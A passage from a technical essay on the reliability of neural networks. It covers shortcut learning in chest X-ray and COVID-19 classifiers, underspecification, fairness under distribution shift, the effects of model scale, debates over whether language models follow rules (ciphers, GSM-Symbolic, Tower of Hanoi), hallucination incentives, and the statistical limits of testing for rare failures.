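The AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals that had supplied the training data. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. A network can score higher on the mixed test by telling the hospitals apart, since nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every image by its hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the image, gives an AUC of 0.861.

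A network that the researchers trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but covering the token would not have hidden which hospital an image came from. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

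To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused this, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC on held-out images rose to 0.899, while the AUC in Indiana, if anything, fell, to 0.641.

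That experiment is the strongest part of the study. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The network trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than the networks trained on just one, which scored 0.725 (NIH) and 0.756 (Mount Sinai). So pooling the data did not obviously make the network worse, but it did produce a test score that should not have been trusted.

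Training a network entirely at one's own hospital does not guarantee that it will be free of hidden biases either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish emergency-department scans from inpatient scans, and the pneumonia rates differed, at 32.8% for emergency scans and 41.1% for inpatient scans. Only afterwards, by looking through the images, did the researchers discover that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

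### COVID-19 detection

Early in the pandemic, many research groups took their COVID-positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another. This is the hospital example with rates of 100% and 0%, so a network can use any consistent difference between the collections to get the right answer. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt networks of this kind to find out what they had learned.

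The positive images came from a public repository of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the negative ones came from the NIH. The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images, whose positives and negatives came from the same region. These networks also did well on held-out images from their own source and badly on images from elsewhere. The same gap appeared with simpler networks, and when a Spanish image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Different definitions of a positive case are therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

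The researchers also edited images. X-rays carry a small marker that distinguishes left from right, and its style differed between the collections. In one pair of images, putting the marker from the positive image on the negative one multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million (an increase of 13.85 in log-odds). Only four of 1,000 swaps using random patches of the same size raised the odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds, apparently because the positive images tended to be framed that way.

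Testing at another hospital exposed these networks, but it can miss a shortcut that exists at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, in outside images as well as in their own. If either is related to COVID-19 at both hospitals, it inflates the outside score too. Zech and colleagues give a worse example. Patients with a collapsed lung often already have a chest tube to treat it. A network that detects the tube could pass tests at every hospital that follows this practice but miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones it needs to find.

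*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, reports that networks with strong AUCs on their own data lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) on outside data, while most still detected over 85% of cases. This suggests that the problem is frequent but varies in size, and that networks are not generally useless outside their home hospital. Data collection seems to matter more than network design. In an interview with Physics World, Janizek said that new architectures had made little difference in the COVID-19 audit, but better data had made a large difference. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* also supports this. Its checks for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast found them in a COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in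 three collections curated by medical professionals. However, one of those three was the source of the Spanish positive images, so a collection that passes a check for two particular shortcuts may still be unsafe to combine with another.

### Networks that tie on the test

In the hospital example, using the marker lowers the loss, so any well-trained network will use it. But a network can also learn a shortcut it doesn't need. Suppose the lungs and the marker were each enough to diagnose every patient. Then a network using either would score 100%, and nothing in the training data or the test would favour one over the other.

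D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. Let $R_D(f)$ be the expected loss of a network $f$ on the training distribution $D$. A training procedure is underspecified if the set

$$F^* = \{\, f : R_D(f) \le R_{\min} + \varepsilon \,\}$$

contains many different networks, where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest loss achievable and $\varepsilon$ is too small to matter. A held-out test estimates $R_D$, so it can't distinguish between the members of $F^*$. Which one a developer gets depends on details such as the random starting values of the weights.

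D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers in the same way except for the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. All 50 scored about 75.9% on the standard test of ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then gave them stress tests, which probe behaviour that the standard test doesn't cover. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A network's score on the standard test did little or nothing to predict its accuracy on these images. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, pairs of networks gave different answers 51% of the time on average.

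The fall in accuracy is ordinary distribution shift, but the spread is the evidence for underspecification. If every network had been bound to learn the same shortcut from the data, their accuracy would have fallen by about the same amount. The researchers found a similar spread in language models. They trained five copies of Google's BERT from different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 networks had nearly equal test scores, between 0.87 and 0.90. Yet the correlation between how strongly each network associated professions with men or women and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

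Networks with weak gender associations did about as well on the test as networks with strong ones, so in this case avoiding the shortcut reduced accuracy little, if at all. But a stress test evaluates one particular set of weights. If a hospital retrains its network, even with the same code and data, it gets a new network, and the old stress test results may not apply to it.

### Does fairness carry over to another hospital?

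A developer who knows which groups to protect can measure the gap between them and try to close it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Nature Medicine, 2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap stays closed when a network is used in a new setting. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks and six training methods, some designed to protect the worst-off group or to remove information about age, race or sex. For the three tasks that involved detecting a disease, they measured the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the network missed. For the fourth, which involved identifying healthy X-rays, they measured the difference in the share of ill patients the network declared healthy.

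With ordinary training, the gaps were as large as 30% between age groups. Networks whose internal features carried more information about a patient's demographic group also tended to have larger gaps. This correlation is consistent with demographic shortcuts, but a network can contain such information without using it. On held-out images from Boston, several of the special methods closed the gaps while keeping the overall AUC about the same.

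The researchers then ran the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks with a higher overall AUC in Boston generally also had a higher one elsewhere. Fairness was much less predictable. For 16 combinations of task and demographic attribute, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs and age, it was 0.98, so choosing the fairest network in Boston would have worked well. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so fairer networks in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations had a negative correlation, and three more had only a weak positive one.

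Fairness carried over reasonably well in half of the combinations, but a hospital has no obvious way to know in advance whether its own case is one of them. The researchers found that networks with less demographic information in their features were often the fairest in new places. This is a useful rule of thumb for choosing among candidates, but it doesn't replace measuring the fairness gap at the new hospital.

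### Has scale reduced the problem?

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests whether much larger models, trained on far more varied data, have less need for shortcuts. It covers 194 public models that match images with text descriptions. In one of its tests, UrbanCars, the model must tell city cars from country cars. Researchers have pasted each car onto a city or country background and added an object such as a traffic light or a cow, which gives the model two possible shortcuts. The hardest groups are those in which the background and the object both point to the wrong answer.

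Across the 194 models, the rank correlation between model size and ImageNet accuracy was 0.68. (A value of 1 would mean that larger models always did better, and 0 that size made no difference.) The correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was only 0.05. Training data size had a correlation of 0.59 with ImageNet accuracy and 0.41 with worst-group accuracy. Larger models might have had different training data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model had better ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 such comparisons. Its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was higher in 12 and lower in 13, and was 4.2 points lower on average.

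A high average score was also a poor guide for choosing a model. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86% on UrbanCars.

Carefully filtered training data appeared to help. Models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point gap to filtering alone, which seems too strong because the models also differed in other ways. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that more data does not necessarily help in medical imaging, presumably because more images from the same two hospitals would bring more of the same markers.

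The largest model in that study had 3.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Yang, Lee and colleagues tested larger models that answer questions about images, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for errors caused by shortcuts, such as answering that it is raining because someone in a sunny scene is holding an umbrella. To confirm each suspected shortcut, they generated images with and without the misleading feature and kept the question only if at least one of three leading models did much worse when the feature was present. This left 124 questions.

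On the original images, all 15 models scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The best models scored 37.9%, and o3 scored 29.0%, compared with its 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. These figures exaggerate the problem, because the researchers had selected questions that a leading model got wrong. In a fairer comparison, using newly generated images with the same misleading features, o3 scored 50.0%, still about 35 points below its ordinary score. Size made no consistent difference. The 90-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2 did worse than the 11-billion version, while the larger of two Qwen models did slightly better than the smaller one on the original images and about the same on the new ones.

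Telling GPT-4o to watch for misleading features raised its score on the original images from 16% to 42%, so part of the failure lay in how the model used the visual information it had. Models still have this kind of trouble. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, from August 2026, names associating objects with their usual backgrounds as an important reason such models report objects that are not in the image.

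Scale brings some gains. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their pixelation test with a larger classifier pretrained on a much bigger image collection, and average accuracy rose from 19.7% to 55.5%. On low-contrast images, accuracy rose from 9.1% to 46.2%, but the spread between seeds more than doubled. In text, the dialect study described earlier found more covert prejudice in larger models. On this evidence, larger models and training sets make networks better on average and often more robust, but a larger model does not reliably depend less on shortcuts. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which could depend less on shortcuts, though a high average score would not be enough to establish that.

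## Do neural networks follow rules or statistical patterns?

A network that recognises pneumonia by a hospital's marker has learned a pattern that merely accompanies the disease. Some critics argue that networks learn only such patterns, even when they seem to calculate or reason. This argument goes further than Brynjolfsson and McAfee's claim that it may be impossible to prove a network right in all cases. Arithmetic, ciphers and puzzles are good tests of the critics' argument because they have exact rules. A rule works as well on a rare case as on a common one, so if a network's accuracy depends on how common the case is, it isn't simply applying the rule.

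### Likely and unlikely answers

Language models start by learning to predict the next word, which favours likely text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that this would make the models better at exact tasks when the right answer was a likely piece of text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a counting task in which GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when there were 30 letters and 17% when there were 29, presumably because writers use the number 30 more often.

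The frequency of the task mattered too. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence correctly when the shift was 13, but turned the same sentence into one about the apocalypse when the shift was 12. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

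Bayes' rule shows how a likely answer can displace a correct one:

$$\Pr(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \propto \Pr(\text{input} \mid \text{answer}) \times \Pr(\text{answer}).$$

Suppose a network counts imprecisely, and its count fits 29 letters three times as well as 30. If 30 is ten times as common in text, the combined odds favour 30 by ten to three. If the network counted exactly, the count would rule out 30, and how often 30 appears in text would make no difference. So these results are evidence that GPT-4 applied a rule imprecisely and leaned towards common text where the rule left it uncertain, not that it had no rule at all. Nobody could guess an unlikely string of words exactly, so even 13% accuracy on unlikely text means that GPT-4 was decoding letters, though badly.

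A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. But it did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For instance, it correctly formed acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for the first letter. A gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison indicates that training for reasoning reduced the dependence on common text without removing it.

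### School problems with a detail changed

GSM8K is a set of over 8,000 school arithmetic problems that developers long used to test language models. Its questions may have leaked into training data, so *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. The score of Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to an average of 79.1%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%.

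Mirzadeh and colleagues also treated the variation in scores between versions as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma's best and worst scores on the 50 sets of 100 questions were more than 12 points apart. This is weak evidence, because a model with an independent 79.1% chance on every question would have scores with a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, which is more than Gemma's 3.0. The drop from the original questions is also disputed. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it is not statistically significant under the assumptions preferred by Desi Ivanova and colleagues, who criticized the paper.

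A second experiment, which added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer, had much larger effects. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The added clauses lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, and from 80.7% to 18.0% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model.

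This looks like another shortcut. Almost every number in a school problem enters the calculation, so using all of them usually works. A child might also subtract the small kiwis, suspecting that the question mentions them for a reason, but some of the errors are harder to excuse. When one question gave today's prices, mentioned that they had been 10% lower last year, and asked what the customer should pay now, o1-preview subtracted the 10%.

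The strongest model, o1-preview, had less trouble with added clauses when they were necessary. When the researchers added two steps that affected the answer, the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 9B fell to 41.8%, but o1-preview scored 94.0%, about the same as before. So o1-preview could carry out longer calculations, and its remaining weakness was deciding which facts to use in them.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

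In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a more dramatic failure in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle of adjustable size, and a simulator checked every move. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^n-1$ moves.

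Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The models began to fail at about eight disks (255 moves), and their accuracy fell to zero as more disks were added. Near the point where they began to fail, they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. In River Crossing, where pairs of people cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that its training data contained few examples of this puzzle.

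*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, attributed the models' failures to the experiment's design. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the experiment penalized models for not solving it. A full list of moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would take about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 allowed. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, several models nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials.

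Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But they pointed out that the output limit could not explain the main result, because with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves. Lawsen's program test is inconclusive because many textbooks contain programs for this puzzle, and the models could have memorised one.

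In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still struggled from about eight disks. On solvable crossings, however, it reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four, which takes almost 200 trips. That puzzle is long but easy, because two pairs can cross and one pair can row back each time without anyone being separated from their partner. The hardest crossings for Gemini had only four or five pairs and a boat for three.

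A more convincing explanation of the Hanoi result is that small errors accumulate. If each move is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a solution with $m$ moves is entirely correct with probability $p^m$. At $p = 0.99$, this probability is 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this kind of explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks relabelled at random so that memorised solutions would not work. Accuracy collapsed as before, and the accuracy curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate.

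Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate per move must grow with the size of the puzzle, though. If half of the eight-disk attempts go wrong by move 40, the same rate would spoil about two-fifths of the five-disk attempts, but the model made almost no errors on those. This makes it less reliable than a program, which applies the same rule at any size, but still very different from a system with no rule.

Newer models have not fully overcome the problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi drops sharply once the solution becomes too long for the model to keep track of the disks. A system built around language models can go much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested such a system on the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes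 1,048,575 moves. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, a system must get no more than about one move in 1.5 million wrong.

### A network that learned an exact method

Failures like these can't show what a network has learned, because a poorly executed rule and a good imitation of one can produce similar errors. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, instead examined the internal workings of small networks they had trained on modular addition, which works like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their work, uses a "clock" with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112.

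The network turns each number into an angle and adds the numbers by adding the angles. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. For a whole number $k$, let $\omega = 2\pi k/113$. The network represents $a$ by $\cos\omega a$ and $\sin\omega a$, does the same for $b$, and combines them using

$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b$$

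and the matching formula for the sine. It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

This score is 1 if $c$ is the correct answer and lower for every other $c$. With $k=1$, the answers on either side of the correct one score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer, but with $k=30$ they score −0.10. The network adds up the scores for several values of $k$, so the correct answer stands out.

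We can prove with school trigonometry that this method works for every pair of numbers. Nobody programmed it; the network learned it by lowering its average loss on examples, so statistical training can produce an exact rule. Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorised its training examples, then gradually built the general method while the memorised answers were still in the same weights, and finally removed those answers.

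Two networks can both add correctly but use different methods. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that researchers have found two such methods, which they call "Clock" and "Pizza". All of these networks are tiny and do only one task, while a general language model has to handle addition along with everything else it does.

### Two routes to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the company, calculates 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths that together give 95. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

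Combining the two paths gives the exact answer whenever the estimate is close enough. If the first path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. If the estimate is too far out, the last digit should still be right, but the answer will be wrong by a multiple of ten. The last-digit path behaves like a rule and the other is closer to a statistical estimate, so there is no good answer to the question of which one the model "really" uses.

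When asked how it got the result, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one, which did not match the calculation the researchers had traced. Anthropic cautions that its method shows only part of what happens inside the model. The tracing is therefore good evidence that these two paths exist, but weaker evidence that nothing else contributes.

### Why models state falsehoods confidently

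A network can find the rule for addition, but there is no rule for a stranger's birthday. This difference is central to the argument of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025), which uses "hallucination" to mean plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

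Kalai and colleagues relate writing answers to a task that looks easier, judging whether a given answer is valid. In their test, half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors. Any language model can judge these statements by accepting those to which it assigns more than a certain probability. A model that seldom writes errors must assign them little probability, so it would also judge well. If judging well is impossible, the model must therefore write errors. Under their main inequality, the rate of errors in a model's writing is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements in the test. The inequality also includes correction terms, which are small if there are many more plausible errors than valid answers and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.

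If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Correcting the text would not fix this, because Kalai and colleagues show that errors would arise even from training data that contained none.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but common tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then pays only if

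$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model gains nothing by guessing unless it is at least 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing the scoring of the main tests in this way, since adding a few special tests for hallucination would leave the incentive in place.

The argument explains errors about arbitrary facts well, but it does not imply that a model must get addition wrong, because a learned rule can separate right sums from wrong ones perfectly. Earlier mathematical work on hallucination should be read with more caution. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework of Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth. It defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it writes something absent from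 Wikipedia, even a correct proof of a new theorem.

### Research mathematics in 2026

New theorems are now a realistic example. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, a Japanese press report from September 2026, puts the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 97.6%. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98% and adds that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems. Later that month, henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reported that Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved.

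A model could score highly on a fixed set of problems because its training data included similar ones, which was the worry about GSM8K. Open problems are better evidence because nobody had written down a solution for a model to copy, though here the claim comes from the company selling the model. Even so, it is hard to see how a system that only matched surface patterns could do this well on research problems. The kiwi errors and the Hanoi collapse were real, but they did not reliably predict what later models could do.

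*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee's analysis for Epoch AI, reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability. On the software engineering index it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

### Ability and guarantee

A single clear case of a network reasoning refutes the claim that networks cannot reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. A model that solves a new research problem with a valid argument meets that definition, even if it learned the steps from human text. A critic could reply that real reasoning requires applying rules without mistakes, but people would fail that test too.

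None of these successes refutes the separate claim that a network's reasoning carries no guarantee for the next case. A guarantee covers every case, and no number of solved problems can establish that. If Astra's 97.6% score applied independently to each new problem, Astra would still make at least one mistake in about 22% of runs of ten problems. A score also may not hold when the circumstances change. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles with unexplained rules, Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps, but 62.7% in the standard set-up.

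The modular addition network is an exception, because researchers know its method and can try all 12,769 pairs of numbers. Nobody understands a large language model that well. Such a model might correctly state the 2,385 psig shutdown limit and explain the reason for it, but its explanation would not show how it will respond to the next set of readings. Similarly, Claude said it had carried the one when it added 36 and 59, but it had actually used a different method. A program that checks formal proofs can still guarantee individual answers, but only if they pass the check.

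## How much can testing show about rare failures?

No proof checker exists for a diagnosis or a steering decision, so networks in these roles are usually judged by a long series of tests. A few thousand tests are enough to measure an error rate of a few per cent. Safety engineers often need much lower rates, such as one failure in 10,000 emergencies or one in a billion hours, and even a perfect test record may be very weak evidence that a network meets them.

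### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails each test with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a clean run is improbable, so a clean run is evidence that $p$ is small. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any $p$ that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

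$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. To claim at most one failure in 10,000 demands (a demand is an occasion when the system has to act), the developer needs about 30,000 such tests. For 99% confidence the number is 46,000, according to a table in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015). If one test fails, the number needed for 95% confidence rises to about 47,000.

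Passing is also difficult. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 demands has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure, while a system with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74% chance. The developer therefore needs a system much better than the claim to have a good chance of supporting it.

For a system that runs continuously, testing is counted in hours instead of demands. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 342,000 years. This target comes from civil aviation, and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends it as reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure from that one system, and an aircraft has many such systems.

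### Ordinary software has the same problem

None of this is peculiar to neural networks. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a bleak conclusion about conventional programs at NASA's Langley Research Center. A program, like a network with fixed weights, is either right or wrong on a given input. Its failures look random because nobody knows when the outside world will supply an input that it gets wrong. If it receives $K$ inputs an hour and fails on each with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

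$$1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-pKt}.$$

A flight computer might receive ten inputs a second. To keep the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight below one in a billion, the chance of failure on each input, $p$, must be below about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$. If the computer only just met that target, testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would wait 114 years.

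Littlewood and Strigini got much the same answer by a different route. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then watches it run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. An observer who expects a million after such a test must have more or less expected a million beforehand. That expectation could come from other evidence, such as a good record for the development method. But Littlewood and Strigini found that such evidence is usually weak, and that combining several kinds of it helps but still doesn't justify that much confidence.

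Developers can also lower the failure rate by repairing the faults that testing reveals, but the returns diminish quickly. In data that Littlewood and Strigini give from a command and control system, testing for almost 12 times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, while the remaining faults rarely cause failures and so take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated one experimental program's rate of improvement to the aviation target and estimated that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find. A repair may also introduce a new fault, which testing can rule out only through another long run without failures.

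Testing can show more about systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day could be tested to the aviation target in 1.3 years, if each test took a tenth of a second. An emergency system with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands needs only the 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible if engineers can simulate the demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that people often cite their earlier article for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set no such limit, because what testing can show depends on the system and the budget. They added that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers then have to worry about whether the simulator is realistic and the software that marks the answers is right.

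### Why redundant versions do not escape the bound

Engineers protect a plant against a broken sensor by installing several sensors. Similarly, software engineers can have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent. Two versions would then fail together in about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, yet testing would only need to show that each version fails no more than once in a million runs.

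That calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, as Butler and Finelli point out, the chance of a system failure in any one hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in the 1980s with 27 separately written versions of one program. Across a million inputs, several versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

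One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose one input in 1,000 is difficult, and each of two versions gets half of the difficult inputs wrong and all the others right. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. Suppose also that nobody copied anyone's mistakes, and that the two versions fail independently within the difficult inputs. Both then fail on a quarter of the difficult inputs, which is one input in 4,000. That is a thousand times as often as if their failures were independent across all inputs, when both would fail on one input in 4 million.

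Testing can't easily establish independence either. Butler and Finelli describe two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. If the failures were independent, the versions would fail together only once in 10 billion hours. Joint failures are therefore 1,000 times as frequent as they would be under independence, yet a 100-year test would probably reveal none.

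Redundancy does help. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) mentions a reanalysis of Knight and Leveson's data in which voting among three versions reduced failures by a factor of five to nine, far less than the factor of hundreds of thousands in the calculation above. Neural networks probably benefit less if they share their training data. Three networks trained on the X-rays from hospitals A and B would all learn to read the marker, so voting would not correct the resulting errors.

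### What the bound assumes

The bound of $3/n$ holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use, each test is independent of the others, and the system stays the same. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the testers must notice every failure.

The first of these conditions is the hardest to meet. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in use must be identical to the mix in testing, not just similar. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that is switched on by a particular combination of inputs. The operating records contain no such combination, because nobody regards maintenance as normal use. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail each time, however long it has run without failure before.

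Distribution shift does the same to a network. Suppose a network passes 30,000 tests without a failure, so that its developer claims a failure rate below one in 10,000. In real use, 1% of the inputs come from a region that the tests never covered, and the network gets half of them wrong. Its true failure rate is then at least

$$0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005,$$

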